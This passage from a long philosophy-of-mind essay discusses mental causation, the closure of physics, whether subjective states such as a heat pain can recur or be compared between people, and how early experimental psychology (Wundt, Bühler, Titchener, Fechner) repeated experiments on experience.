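| Nonreductive physicalism, if B is just some neurons firing | The neurons fire in a dish, or with different connections | No |
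| Nonreductive physicalism, if B also includes everything else needed to move the hand | There is no such case | The question doesn't arise |
| Property dualism | Everything physical is the same, but the law linking B with pain fails once | Yes |

A nonreductive physicalist can therefore deny that the pain and B overdetermine the movement. Neurons in a dish give rise to neither pain nor hand movements, and the conditions they need for one are much the same as those they need for the other. The dualist can't use this defence, because she thinks that B and the pain are connected only by a law that could have failed. Bennett concludes that the exclusion argument counts against dualism but not against nonreductive physicalism, so it supports physicalism without supporting reduction.

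She also thinks this defence achieves what people credit to difference-making. Anyone who defines causes by what depends on them still has to distinguish Ana's movement from a death by two bullets, and only the relation between the causes can do that. In a note she reports a similar argument by Barry Loewer. If the dualist imagines the pain gone and as little else changed as possible, B is still there and the hand still moves, so the pain makes no difference. List and Menzies therefore need as tight a link between pain and brain as Bennett does.

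Bennett's reply has two drawbacks. It requires that B, suitably described, metaphysically necessitate pain, so it fails if zombies are possible. It also means that pain has no causal power of its own. Bennett accepts this and says that physicalists have to accept it anyway, because they think the physical facts account for all causal powers. A view on which the pain contributes something extra to the movement would be dualist.

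Some grounding physicalists have trouble using Bennett's defence. It works if "necessary" means that B can't occur without the pain under any laws or principles whatever, but Schaffer calls something necessary if it holds in every world with our grounding principles. If a dualist can't answer the exclusion argument by deciding to call only worlds with our laws of nature "possible", it isn't obvious that Schaffer can answer it with his definition. He would have to show that grounding connects pain with B more closely than a law does, and Pautz doubts that it does.

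One could also give up line 4 and accept that the hand's movement has two independent sufficient causes every time. This is consistent, but it implies that the hand would have moved without the pain. It also implies a vast number of coincidences, unless some law makes the two causes occur together.

### Strong emergence and the closure of physics

The remaining option is to give up line 3, as Descartes did when he held that the soul moves the body. Modern defenders of this option usually speak of emergence, a word with two meanings.

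A property is weakly emergent if the physical laws fix everything about it but nobody could in practice predict or explain it from them. For example, a traffic jam can creep backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards, which someone who had only studied single cars might not expect. But each driver brakes because of the car in front, and the jam has no further effect on them. A property is strongly emergent if it brings new causes and effects that don't reduce to the fundamental physical laws. Unlike weak emergence, this conflicts with closure. If Ana's pain were strongly emergent, it would make some neurons in her brain fire when physics alone, correctly applied, implied that they wouldn't.

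To find evidence for strong emergence, scientists would need to calculate from physics and chemistry what certain cells in Ana's brain should do, given every input they receive, and then find that the cells did something else. Being unable to do the calculation wouldn't be enough, because weak emergence also predicts that many such calculations will fail. The deviation would have to appear when she is in pain and disappear when she is under anaesthetic or when the same cells receive the same inputs in a dish. It would also have to follow a pattern that a law mentioning pain, or the organisation of her whole brain, could predict. The effect might be statistical, since signals often fail to cross from one neuron to the next. Feelings could change the odds of a signal crossing without breaking any exact law, but a large enough sample would reveal the change.

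Nobody has found a physical event that needs a non-physical cause, though nobody has been able to look very thoroughly. The evidence for closure comes mostly from tests that physics could have failed but passed. In the 1890s Max Rubner kept dogs in a sealed chamber and found that the heat they gave off matched the energy in their food to within about 1%, so no large amount of energy was coming from anywhere else. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley calculated from measured electric currents how fast a pulse should travel along a squid's giant nerve fibre. Their answer was 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2. Emergentists have also lost their best examples. In 1925 C. D. Broad thought nobody could ever deduce the properties of a chemical compound from those of its elements, but by 1927 physicists were using quantum mechanics to explain how two hydrogen atoms bond.

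None of this rules out a small effect that occurs only in the brains of conscious animals. But anyone who believes in one has to give up hope of what Kim, quoted in Metapsychology, calls "a complete and comprehensive physical theory of all physical phenomena". The advantage is that Ana's pain would do something that nothing else does. On every other reply that leaves the pain irreducible, the physical causes are already enough to move her hand.

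### Can experiments test theories of consciousness if physics is closed?

Kleiner and Hartmann (2021), in *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice*, attack closure from a different direction. They argue that if it is true, no experiment can choose between theories of consciousness. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Scientists have to store or transmit the result of any experiment, for example as magnetised regions on a hard disk, ink on paper or sound waves.
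2. Physical events fix what is stored. Two copies of a disk can't hold different data unless some region is magnetised differently.
3. A theory that respects closure doesn't change anything that natural science implies about physical events.
4. So all such theories imply the same data in every experiment.

They prove this formally. Let P be all the physical events that a finished natural science would describe, and let P₁ and P₂ be the physical events to which two theories of consciousness are committed. If both theories respect closure, P₁ and P₂ lie within P. Let d be the function that takes a set of physical events to the data on the laboratory's disks. Both theories have to include the events in those disks, or there would be no experiment, so

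d(P₁) = d(P) = d(P₂).

Suppose that, according to one theory, pain requires only activity in the insula, and according to another, it also requires activity in the prefrontal cortex. When Ana pulls her hand out and says "That hurts", both theories describe every neuron, muscle and sound wave the same way. They differ only on whether she was in pain, which has no separate entry on the disk.

Kleiner and Hartmann conclude that the closure of the physical is "unscientific". They apply this to functionalist, identity and illusionist theories, and to the two theories in the Cogitate experiment. They argue that either experimenters have tacitly assumed that consciousness changes what physics predicts, or the experimenters' conclusions are in doubt. In their view, theories should state how consciousness affects reports, which requires making claims within natural science. A strong emergentist's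 theory would meet this demand, since it implies different data than physics alone does.

The most doubtful of the argument's assumptions is in line 3. Closure is the claim that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, and someone can accept it and still be wrong about which physical events occur. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory accept closure, but the theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture disappeared, and the Cogitate team didn't find it. On Kleiner and Hartmann's definition, a theory with a false physical prediction doesn't respect closure, because the predicted event isn't in P. They do allow that experiments may show a theory to be wrong about physical events. So they have proved only that theories which agree about *all* the physical facts can't be told apart by physical facts.

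This is less surprising, but it still matters, because a theorist can often correct the neuroscience and keep the same account of consciousness. Experimenters then rely on a further assumption, that people who say they are in pain usually are. Suppose a patient whose prefrontal cortex is inactive puts a hand in ice water and says it hurts. Given this assumption, her words count against the theory that pain requires prefrontal activity. Kleiner and Hartmann deliberately leave out such assumptions when they work out what a theory implies. This is a demanding standard, because scientists test hardly any theory without them. Kleiner and Hartmann could answer that no recorded data can test the assumption about reports of pain. That is true if the rival theories agree on everything physical, and the choice between them then depends on how plausible the assumption is.

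An identity theorist has a reason, unavailable to an epiphenomenalist, to trust reports of conscious experience. If the pain is brain activity B, then it helps to cause the words "That hurts" without changing anything in physics. This explains how consciousness could affect reports while physics remains causally closed, though it doesn't show that the pain is B rather than some other activity.

The argument also assumes, as Kleiner and Hartmann state in a note, that nobody can deduce the facts about consciousness from the physical facts, or at least not in practice without experiments. Functionalists who think that the word "pain" simply means a state with a certain causal role can reject this assumption. If they are right, a complete physical description of Ana would settle whether she is in pain, so theories that agreed on the description but disagreed about the pain couldn't all be consistent.

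One might also deny that evidence has to be something a laboratory can store. Ana knows whether her hand hurts. If it does and a theory implies that it doesn't, she has reason to reject the theory, whatever the disk contains. Kleiner and Hartmann reply that science is a shared activity, so what she finds by introspection has to reach other scientists through some physical channel. That is true of science, but Ana can still know more than she can prove to other scientists.

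Finally, theories that imply the same data can still differ in ways that matter. Physicalists identify pain with B, rather than linking the two by a dualist law, because identity is simpler, and they don't claim that any measurement favours it. Kleiner and Hartmann call an assumption unscientific if it makes all theories that obey it empirically indistinguishable. Even if closure were unscientific in this sense, it could still be true, and the difficulty it creates for studying consciousness would be a strange reason to believe that pain affects neurons.

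## Why a subjective state may never occur twice

Scientists who trust Ana's reports of pain still need to be able to reproduce their results. Physicists can measure the temperature of a gas repeatedly, but it is less clear that anyone can have the same feeling twice. The best-known argument that nobody can starts from the claim that feelings depend on the brain.

### One heat pulse, rated twice

Suppose a researcher rests a small metal probe on Ana's forearm, heats it to 47°C for three seconds and asks how much it hurt, from 0 for no pain to 100 for the worst pain she can imagine. Ana says 60. Ten minutes later the researcher repeats the test, and Ana says 52. There are four reasons to doubt that the researcher has produced the same pain twice, and people often confuse them.

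| Problem | In the experiment | A parallel outside psychology |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recurrence | Ana is never in exactly the same state again | No two swings of a pendulum are exactly alike |
| Carry-over | She remembers saying 60, and her skin may still be sensitive | A rubber band is looser after the first stretch |
| Observation | Attending to the pain in order to rate it may change it | A cold thermometer cools the tea it measures |
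| Comparison | Only Ana feels the pulses, and she can't feel both at once | None that is obvious |

These problems can occur separately. If a drug erased Ana's memory of the first pulse and an ointment fully restored her skin, nothing would carry over to the second, but the researcher still couldn't feel either pain. If a machine let the researcher feel Ana's pains, the comparison problem would disappear, but the second might still be milder because she knew what to expect.

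The researcher could avoid carry-over by giving the second pulse to Ana's neighbour, just as a chemist, who can strike a match only once, tests another from the same box. But this makes the results harder to compare, because someone then has to find out whether his 52 means what Ana's 52 would have meant.

The first pain was a token and can't recur, but the second may belong to the same type. Both were moderate heat pains, so they share that type. It is much more doubtful that they could have felt alike in every respect.

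### Kant's comparison with chemistry

Kant, in *Metaphysical Foundations of Natural Science* (1786), denied that the study of the mind could be a proper science. He thought a study of nature was scientific only as far as it was mathematical, and that little mathematics could be applied to inner events, because they are ordered only in time. Time has one dimension, so a mathematics of the mind would be like a geometry that dealt only with the straight line.

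Kant didn't count chemistry as a proper science either, but he thought psychology fell short even of chemistry. He says we can distinguish inner events in thought but can't hold them apart and recombine them as we choose. We also can't investigate another person's mind in this way (the comparison problem), and observing an inner event can change it (the observation problem).

His point about recombining is easiest to understand through the chemistry of his time. In the 1780s Antoine Lavoisier split water into hydrogen and oxygen and then made water from them again. Ana can distinguish the burning in her arm from her dislike of it and from her dread of the next pulse. But she can't remove the dread, examine the burning by itself and then put the dread back.

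This is true of Ana when she looks inwards, but an experimenter has more options. Telling her that the next pulse will be mild can reduce her dread, and an injury to the insula can take away the unpleasantness of pain and leave the sensation. These methods act on the causes of a feeling, so they don't give the control that Lavoisier had over his gases, but they do separate some of the feeling's parts.

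Kant may not have meant to exclude experiments of this kind. Kraus, in *Quantifying Inner Experience?* (2013), argues that Kant's target was the introspective psychology of Christian Wolff and Alexander Baumgarten, and that his own theory allows feelings to have measurable degrees. But a measurement can be objective only if it is tied to a standard in space that others can also observe, such as the temperature of the probe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Philosophy of Science* reports that interpreters disagree about whether his main complaint was the lack of mathematics or the lack of genuine laws. Wilhelm Wundt, who founded an early psychological laboratory in Leipzig, answered the point about mathematics by arguing that sensations vary in intensity as well as in time, and so have at least two dimensions.

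### James's argument from the brain

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James argues that when we strike the same piano key twice with the same force, we get the same *object* twice, though most people assume we also get the same sensation. We hear the same note again and rarely attend to the sensation by which we hear it. Grass looks the same green to us in sun and in shade, but a painter would have to use dark brown for one part and bright yellow for another. James therefore thinks we are poor judges of whether two sensations received at different times are exactly alike.

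He then gives an argument that they never are:

1. Every sensation corresponds to some process in the brain.
2. Every change in the brain, however small, brings an equal change in the feeling.
3. The brain never returns exactly to an earlier state.
4. So no sensation ever recurs exactly.

If the second pulse had felt exactly like the first, then by line 2 Ana's brain would have been exactly as it was ten minutes before, which contradicts line 3. Line 3 is hard to dispute because, as James points out, a brain state could recur only if everything that happened in between had left no trace. He adds that even a telephone's vibrating plate can run for years without repeating its inner condition, so the far more delicate brain is unlikely to repeat its own.

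James was arguing against Locke and his successors, who thought the mind was built out of simple ideas that come and go without changing. He considered such an idea as mythical as the Jack of Spades.

The argument is awkward for people who think the mind depends on the brain. Experimenters can produce feelings with heat and electric currents because feelings depend closely on the brain, but the same dependence seems to prevent anyone from producing exactly the same feeling twice. A dualist who thinks the body can affect the soul without the soul matching it in every detail has no special reason to deny that a sensation could recur exactly.

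Even if the argument is sound, a subjective state could still approximately recur. James says that something like an earlier brain state may recur, and if feelings change by an *equal* amount, a nearly identical brain state should bring a nearly identical feeling. That is about as much as a researcher could ask for, since physicists don't reproduce their conditions exactly either. But "equal" is the weakest word in line 2, because brain changes and feelings have no common unit, and a small physical difference can matter a great deal, as it did for the neighbouring sites that Lyu and colleagues stimulated.

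### Does every change in the brain change a feeling?

It is tempting to think that James's second line follows from supervenience, but supervenience runs the other way. Let x be Ana during the first pulse and y be Ana during the second:

- supervenience: if x ~ᴾ y, then x ~ᴹ y;
- James: if x ~ᴹ y, then x ~ᴾ y.

Supervenience implies that if Ana is physically the same on both occasions, she feels the same. James needs the converse, that if she feels the same, she is physically the same, at least in her brain.

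The temperature of a gas shows how the first claim can be true and the second false. The molecules in a flask practically never return to an earlier arrangement. An argument like James's would imply that the gas never has the same temperature twice, but it often does, because a vast number of arrangements have the same mean energy. Those who believe mental states are multiply realizable think feelings are like temperature in this respect, so they reject line 2. Identity theorists can reject it too, because if a certain kind of pain is a *type* of brain activity, two slightly different patterns of firing can both belong to that type.

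James supports line 2 by observing that stimuli too weak to have a visible effect alone can have one together. He infers that every change in the brain has some physiological effect, and "presumably" a psychological one too. The first inference may be right, but it doesn't support the second. Ana's brain widens and narrows her pupils all day, and she doesn't feel it. When neurologists passed current through the Stanford patients' brains, current at most sites had no effect that the patients noticed.

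James could answer that their feelings changed slightly without their noticing. An example gives this answer some support. Suppose Ana can't tell a pulse of 47.2°C from one of 47.0°C or one of 47.4°C, but can tell 47.0°C from 47.4°C. If each pair she couldn't tell apart felt exactly alike, and the middle pulse felt the same both times, then the coolest and hottest pulses would also feel exactly alike, yet she can tell them apart. So either she missed a difference, or the middle pulse didn't feel the same both times.

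Lee (2007) makes a related distinction in *Towards a Physical Theory of Subjective Mental States*. He imagines a 23rd-century neuroscientist who can recreate any brain state on demand and asks the subject each time whether she is certain that her experience is different. If she says no, she has failed to report a difference but has not certified that there was none.

However, the fact that people miss some differences between their subjective states doesn't show that every change in the brain produces one. If James explains every report of "no change" as a failure to notice, no report could count against line 2, and the only reason to believe line 2 would be that it seemed natural.

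There is a better argument that *whole* experiences don't recur, one that doesn't need line 2. James observes that when thunder breaks a silence, we hear thunder contrasting with the silence before it, not thunder alone. Similarly, if Ana remembers the first pulse during the second, her experience includes some sense that this is the second. Lee claims that nobody can be certain that two entire experiences are the same, though he allows that aspects of them, such as a shade of blue or a musical tone, readily seem to recur. Comparing two whole experiences requires a third, in which a person thinks about them, and he argues that this alters what she is comparing.

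Lee calls this an uncertainty principle, after Heisenberg's, but the analogy is loose because Heisenberg's principle sets a minimum for the uncertainty and Lee's doesn't. James thought the difficulty was worst for fleeting transitions between thoughts, and he compared trying to observe them to catching a snowflake in a warm hand. He thought we could hold a sensory image in mind and examine it without it changing. If he was right, the pain of a three-second pulse is one of the easier things to observe. The researcher also asked Ana only how much it hurt, which could be the same both times even if nothing else was.

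### Neural responses that drift

James could not measure how much the brain's response to the same thing varies. Neuroscientists long assumed that it varied little, apart from noise. They have since found that in many brain areas the response changes gradually over days and weeks, even when the stimulus and the animal's behaviour stay the same. They call this representational drift.

In 2017 Laura Driscoll and colleagues reported the best-known case. They tracked several hundred neurons in the parietal cortex of mice for a month while the mice navigated a virtual maze, a task they had already learned almost perfectly. According to *Multiple Approaches to the Investigation of Cell Assembly in Memory Research*, the link between the neurons' activity and the task was mostly stable within a day but underwent major reorganisation over weeks. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational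 drift* adds that decoders trained on one day's recordings did worse on recordings from more distant days.

Drift also occurs in some sensory areas. In the visual cortex of mice, responses to simple striped patterns stayed highly stable over weeks, while responses to films of natural scenes drifted (Marks and Goard, 2021, *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*). *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports that responses to smells stayed relatively stable for months. In another part of the smell system, smelling an odour every day halves the drift of the response to it, according to *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex*.

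The main study in people is Roth and Merriam (2023), *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time*. They used brain scans of eight people who had looked at thousands of photographs in more than 30 sessions over a year. For each session they modelled how each small block of the primary visual cortex responded to features of the images, then tested how well the model predicted responses in other sessions. In all eight people, the predictions got worse as the number of sessions in between increased (r = −0.17). But the differences between the responses to different images stayed the same, however many sessions came in between (r = −0.01). If two pictures evoked similar patterns in the first month, they still did so in the last, though both patterns had changed.

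Paulsen, Masaracchia and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term Variability in Visual Processing versus Perceptual Stability*, found something similar with magnetic recordings of brain activity. One woman looked at the same 118 images on several days spread over about five months. A program could partly predict the day on which she had seen an image from her brain's response alone. Another program, trained to tell animals from objects, got up to 63.0% right when tested on the same day and 61.8% on other days, compared with about 50% for guessing. Its accuracy on other days did not fall as the time between training and testing grew. The same held for four other participants, and the team could also predict the day for three of them.

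Another analysis, *Representational drift under spontaneous activity* (2025), reports a correlation of only about 0.4 between responses to the same stimulus in different sessions, where exact repetition would give 1. It describes the drift as roughly a rotation, in which the position of each stimulus changes but their relative positions remain stable, much as turning a map moves every town without changing the distances between them.

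Some of the drift may have causes other than a change in how the brain responds to the same thing. According to *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, part of it comes from changes in how the senses sample a stimulus. If people look at a different part of a picture on a later day, for example, their eyes send the brain a different signal. The drift Roth and Merriam found disappeared when they subtracted each session's average response, which suggests a shifting baseline, and they mention declining alertness as a possible cause. Paulsen and colleagues could not completely rule out a change in the scanner's surroundings. The evidence for drift in taste is also uncertain. In *Tastes and retronasal odours evoke a shared flavour-specific neural code*, decoders for taste in the human insula did worse across days than within a day, but the difference was only just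 statistically significant (p = .044), and decoders for smell showed no such decline.

These findings add to the already strong case for James's third line by showing that the changes can be large enough to measure. They don't settle his second, because the participants in Paulsen's study only looked at the pictures, and nobody asked whether a strawberry looked the same in June as in January. If it did, two quite different patterns of activity went with one experience, as the comparison with temperature would lead us to expect. If its look had shifted slightly, a participant might not have noticed. The mice's success shows only that they could still find their way.

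The relations between responses stayed stable, which gives some reason to think that experience did too. This suggests that recognising a strawberry depends on how its pattern differs from the patterns for other things, and perhaps how it looks depends on this as well. But the evidence is also compatible with the look of every colour changing slowly while all the similarities between colours remained. Ana would then sort and name things exactly as before. She could notice the change only by remembering how tomatoes used to look, and her memories might have changed along with her vision.

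### Velmans on what repetition means

The psychologist Velmans argues in *Intersubjective Science* (1999) that observations can't be repeated exactly in physics any more than in psychology. Every observation is somebody's experience, and each one is unique, even when the same person looks at the same thing under the same conditions. When physicists say they have repeated an observation, they mean they judge two observations similar enough to be instances of one type.

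Velmans's argument depends on an example in which an experimenter studies a subject who is looking at a light. By convention, the experimenter "observes" the light and the subject's brain, while the subject merely "experiences" the light. Suppose they turn their heads, so that the experimenter attends only to the light and the subject watches the experimenter's brain. They have swapped roles, yet the light looks just as it did before. Velmans concludes that what a physicist observes and what a subject experiences do not differ in kind. In both physics and psychology, anyone who carries out certain procedures under certain conditions should observe or experience a certain result. For example, people who stare at a red spot report a green after-image, and anybody with normal colour vision can try it.

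This is a good answer to the worry about exact recurrence. James could accept most of it, since he agrees that we experience the same *species* of pain over and over. Whether the researcher has repeated Ana's pain then depends on which type of pain is meant. Her two pains are both "moderate heat pain" but apparently not both "pain of 60". Velmans's rule also allows for carry-over, because it covers conditions inside the observer, such as attentiveness. If Ana is calmer at the second pulse than at the first, the researcher hasn't quite followed the same procedure. Velmans recognises that observing an experience may alter it and treats this as a separate problem of method.

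The comparison problem is harder for Velmans, who grants that we cannot be certain other people experience red and green as we do. He says that in ordinary life and in science we adopt the *working assumption* that similar observers have similar experiences of the same stimulus.

But physicists and chemists don't need this assumption to the same extent. Velmans is right that they rely on experience too, but their claims aren't about experience. Suppose two chemists dip litmus paper into a liquid, and red things look to one the way green things look to the other. Both learned to call the colour of tomatoes "red", so both say that the paper has turned red, and both are right that the liquid is acid. The difference between their experiences doesn't matter, because their claim is about the liquid. It would matter if they were describing an after-image, because they would be using the same words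 for different experiences.

### The inverted spectrum

The supposition about the chemists dates back at least to 1690, when John Locke imagined that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produced in another's. Neither man would ever find out, because both would use the names of the colours in the same way. Philosophers call this the inverted spectrum.

Some swaps of colour experience could be detected. The purest yellow is much lighter than the purest blue, so someone whose experiences of yellow and blue were swapped would either see lemons as dark, which other people could discover by asking him, or see a blue that is both light and fully saturated, which may be impossible to experience. A swap can stay hidden only if it preserves every relation between colours that people can report or that shows in their behaviour.

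There could be real cases of people who see red and green reversed. Martine Nida-Rümelin pointed out in 1996 that, according to a genetic model of colour blindness, about 14 men in 10,000 might have the light-sensitive pigments of their red and green cones swapped. Such a man would pass the standard tests for colour vision. Whether grass looks to him as tomatoes look to others would depend on how his brain learned to use the signals. Because his eyes differ physically from other people's, his case would not threaten supervenience, but it would be a problem for the view that the causes and effects of an experience determine what it is like.

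### Experiences that nobody can match across people

Kleiner (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, calls an aspect of experience non-collatable if there is no reasonable method of establishing that two different subjects both have it. His example is the colour of a clear sky. Two people can check that they both call it "blue", that light of the same wavelength reaches their eyes, and even that similar groups of neurons are active in their brains. He argues that these checks do not establish that the sky looks the same to both.

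He thinks the situation is better within one person, because she can recognise some of her own experiences when they return. Ana, for example, might find that artificial strawberry flavour tastes just like the fruit. He admits that this is only an impression of sameness, and James would say such impressions are unreliable when the sensations come at different times. Still, it lets Ana label each experience and reuse the label.

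People can also compare the relations between their experiences. Ana and her neighbour can agree that orange is more like red than like blue. Kleiner uses the mathematical term automorphism for a relabelling that preserves all such relations, and he groups together the labels that automorphisms can exchange. He says science can refer to such a group but cannot single out any of its members.

A small example shows how this works. Arrange red, yellow, green and blue in a circle in that order, and suppose at first that the only relations are which colours are neighbours and which are opposites. There are eight ways to relabel the circle that leave these relations intact, four rotations and four reflections. Any colour can end up in any place, so all four form one group. Now add the fact that yellow is the lightest. Yellow has to stay where it is, and so does blue, its opposite. Only one real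 change remains possible, exchanging red with green:

{red, yellow, green, blue} → {yellow}, {blue}, {red, green}.

Each further relation that people can agree on may shrink the groups. If red stood in some relation that green didn't, no exchange would remain possible. A sceptic could still say that the neighbour's four colours might be unlike any of Ana's and share only their arrangement. Nothing about the relations could refute this, but it assumes much more than a swap does.

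Kleiner's treatment of the brain is more open to question. Someone who thinks that experiences are brain states will take similar neural activity as good evidence of similar experience. Kleiner replies that a theory linking the two must first be tested, and that testing it requires some way of matching experiences between people. But a neuroscientist could gather evidence for such a theory by studying each person separately. She could establish that a certain kind of activity goes with a certain shade in Ana, relying on Ana's ability to recognise the shade again, and then do the same with Ana's neighbour. If the activity was of the same kind in both and the relations between their colours matched, the simplest hypothesis would be that the shade was the same. This isn't a check on that hypothesis, since the neuroscientist assumes that one law covers both people and can't observe the neighbour's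 experience to confirm it. But supposing a different law for each person, with no physical difference to account for it, would explain the data poorly.

Ana's heat pulses are hard to compare with her neighbour's for a slightly different reason. Pains can be ranked by intensity, but two people can rank them identically and still feel them differently. Her neighbour might feel everything from 0 to 60 as she feels 0 to 30 and still put every pulse in the same order. If both can also judge that the step from 20 to 40 is as large as the step from 40 to 60, the only difference that can remain hidden is a uniform one, in which all his pains are milder than hers in the same proportion. Defining 100 as the worst pain each of them can imagine may not rule this out, because Ana may have given birth while her neighbour has never had anything worse than a broken finger. Her 60 and his 60 would then be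 fractions of different maximum pains.

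## How experiments on subjective states are repeated, and how reliable they are

Nobody can give a person exactly the same pain twice, but psychologists often repeat experiments on pain by producing the same type of pain under similar conditions. Repeating them is worthwhile only if people's reports of their pain are much the same each time and roughly true. Psychologists were already arguing about both requirements in 1907.

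### Wundt's rules

Bredenkamp, in *Grundlagen experimenteller Methoden*, quotes Wundt's 1896 definition of an experiment as an observation in which the observer deliberately influences how the thing observed begins and develops. Wundt thought psychologists needed experiments because they study processes, not lasting objects. A botanist can go back to the same tree, but a psychologist who wants to observe a sensation again has to produce another one.

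In 1907 he set out four rules for doing this properly:

1. The observer should be able to determine when the event occurs.
2. The observer should attend to it as closely as possible and follow its course.
3. The observer should be able to repeat the observation several times under similar circumstances.
4. The experimenter should vary the circumstances systematically, by removing them or changing their strength, to find out which ones matter.

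Wundt called these rules ideals that even physicists only approximate. He asked for *similar* circumstances, so he did not need to show that a sensation can recur exactly.

According to Spener's *Introspecting in the Twentieth Century*, Wundt thought that deliberately watching an experience would distort or destroy it, and he compared psychologists who tried this to Baron Munchausen pulling himself out of a bog by his own hair. He relied instead on the awareness people have of an experience simply by having it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Maximilian Wundt* reports that he used laboratory apparatus to call up the same kind of experience repeatedly, preferably with stimuli the subject did not expect. The subject then had only to make a simple judgment, such as which of two sounds was louder.

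Spener interprets Wundt as excluding thoughts from experiments of this kind. Hatfield (2020), in *Wundt and “Higher Cognition”*, disagrees, pointing out that Wundt discussed experiments that timed how long people took to recognise things and choose between them. On Hatfield's reading, Wundt objected to how some of his colleagues studied thinking, not to their choice of subject.

### Bühler's experiments on thinking

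The colleagues he had in mind worked at Würzburg under his former student Oswald Külpe. One of them, Karl Bühler, put questions and aphorisms to experienced psychologists, who answered yes or no and then described what had gone through their minds. He asked, for example, whether our thought can grasp the nature of thought. A subject who answered yes reported that he had suddenly known what Hegel held against Kant, and that the name "Hegel" came to him only afterwards. Bühler concluded from reports like this that people can have definite thoughts without images or words.

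In a 59-page reply, Wundt called these sham experiments. He objected that the subject did not know the question in advance, so he could not prepare to observe his response, and that a hard question leaves a person no attention for watching how he answers it. Bühler asked many questions of the same sort, but Wundt did not accept this as repetition. Asking the same question again, or a slightly different version of it, would have turned the experiment into a test of memory. Wundt also thought that an experimenter who questions people about their experiences can easily suggest the answers.

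Hatfield explains that Wundt suspected the Würzburg psychologists of a deeper mistake, assuming that people can observe everything in their consciousness. If some of it escapes attention, a subject who reports no image may have had a faint one without noticing it.

Bühler replied to Wundt in 1908, as Van Hezewijk (2023) reports in *Karl Bühler's Research Program and its Heuristics*. He argued that his subjects did not have to watch themselves think, because they answered first and described the experience later. He also argued that Wundt's methods could not have dealt with the problem, because they matched responses to measurable features of a stimulus, whereas an answer to a question depends on what the question means.

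Wundt's complaint about surprise is weak, because a psychologist waiting in a laboratory for a question can hardly be very surprised by it, and Wundt himself recommended unexpected stimuli. His complaint about divided attention has less force when subjects describe their thoughts afterwards, although they may then forget or misremember them. Whether Bühler repeated anything depends on what type of event we count. If the type is "understanding an aphorism", fifty aphorisms give fifty instances of it, even if the subject never hears the same one twice. Mülberger (2022), in *Early Experimental Psychology*, cites a study by Kurt Danziger and Paul Shermer, which found that psychologists of the time generally treated each additional subject as a repetition of the experiment.

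The lack of systematic variation was more serious. Bühler had no way to strengthen or weaken the images that accompany a thought and see what happened to the thought. So he could not tell a thought without images from a thought with images that nobody noticed.

Cristina Massen and Jürgen Bredenkamp re-examined the exchange in 2005 and sided with Wundt, partly because there is now good evidence of mental activity that people cannot report. Van Hezewijk replies that unconscious thinking is as much a problem for Wundt as for Bühler, and that Wundt had no account of how people understand questions. This is a fair defence of Bühler's choice of problem, but it doesn't show that his method could solve it.

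### How the dispute over imageless thought ended

Edward Titchener, another former student of Wundt's, also asked people for detailed descriptions of their experience, but his laboratory at Cornell got the opposite result. His subjects found images and faint bodily sensations in their thoughts. Titchener believed that all conscious experience consists of sensory elements, and concluded that the Würzburg subjects had overlooked some of them. Külpe and his colleagues believed there are also conscious mental acts, and continued to find them.

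*The Schema of Introspection* (Titchener, 1912) shows why neither side could refute the other. Titchener warned against the "stimulus error", in which people describe the object in front of them instead of their experience of it. If an experimenter flashes some letters on a screen and the subject reports different ones, the report may still accurately describe what the subject experienced, so comparing it with the letters cannot test it. This distinction is reasonable, but it removes the most obvious outside check. Titchener admitted that psychologists generally agreed that their methods could not yet fully describe thinking.

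The dispute was never resolved. According to Spener, this kind of introspection had largely ended by the 1920s. Gestalt psychologists, who asked for plain descriptions of how things look and combined them with tests of behaviour, had become influential in Germany. In the United States, behaviourists rejected the study of inner experience, and Titchener's programme had faded by the time he died in 1927. Introspection had acquired a bad name, but *Introspection and the Würzburg School* argues that the school declined more for methodological, biographical and historical reasons than because introspection is inherently flawed. Its leading members had died or moved apart. Still, two groups of trained observers had given contradictory reports that matched their own theories, and neither could say what observation would settle the dispute.

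### Many trials and a fitted curve

Psychologists who study simple sensations can avoid much of this trouble by collecting many small judgments instead of a few long descriptions. Gustav Fechner, a physicist, did this before Wundt had a laboratory. Mülberger reports that Fechner made 24,576 judgments of weights in 1856 and 1857, and that another 16,384 experiments over the next two years confirmed the earlier results. Fechner reasoned that chance variations in single judgments would cancel out if he made enough judgments.

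The mathematics of this is simple. Suppose that Ana's ratings of a 47°C pulse vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 8 points. If the variations are independent, the average of *n* ratings has a standard error of

8/√n.

Averaging over 4 pulses gives a standard error of 4 points, 16 pulses gives 2, and 64 gives 1. The researcher can therefore estimate quite precisely how much such pulses hurt Ana on average.

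He can also look for a threshold. Suppose he gives Ana pairs of pulses, one of them always at 47.0°C, and asks which is hotter. He uses four temperatures for the other pulse and tests each 40 times, in random order.

| Temperature of the other pulse | Times Ana calls it hotter, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 46.7°C | 10 |
| 47.0°C | 20 |
| 47.3°C | 30 |
| 47.6°C | 36 |

A smooth curve fits these results:

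p(T) = 1/(1 + e^(−(T − 47)/0.27)),

where p(T) is the probability that Ana calls a pulse of temperature T hotter. It rises to 75% at 47.3°C, so psychologists would put her threshold at 0.3°C. (Real data would lie near the curve, not exactly on it.) No single pulse has a threshold. It is a property of the way Ana responds to pulses of a certain type, and another researcher can measure it next week. Ernst Weber had found a law of this kind by 1834. As the Stanford Encyclopedia entry on Wundt explains, the smallest increase in a weight that people notice is a constant fraction of the weight:

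ΔI/I = k.

The sensations that went into establishing this law will not occur again, but the law holds for new ones.

These experiments meet Wundt's demands for repetition and variation quite well, but they rely on the trials being sufficiently alike. If Ana gets used to the heat and her rating falls by one point a trial, from 60 to 40, her average over the 21 trials is 50, although she rated only one of the pains at 50. Researchers try to reduce such effects by leaving time between pulses, moving the probe to fresh skin and mixing the order of the temperatures. Averaging brain recordings can also mislead. If the activity jumps in each trial, but at a different moment each time, the average will rise gradually, though the activity did not rise gradually in any trial.

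### Sampling ordinary experience

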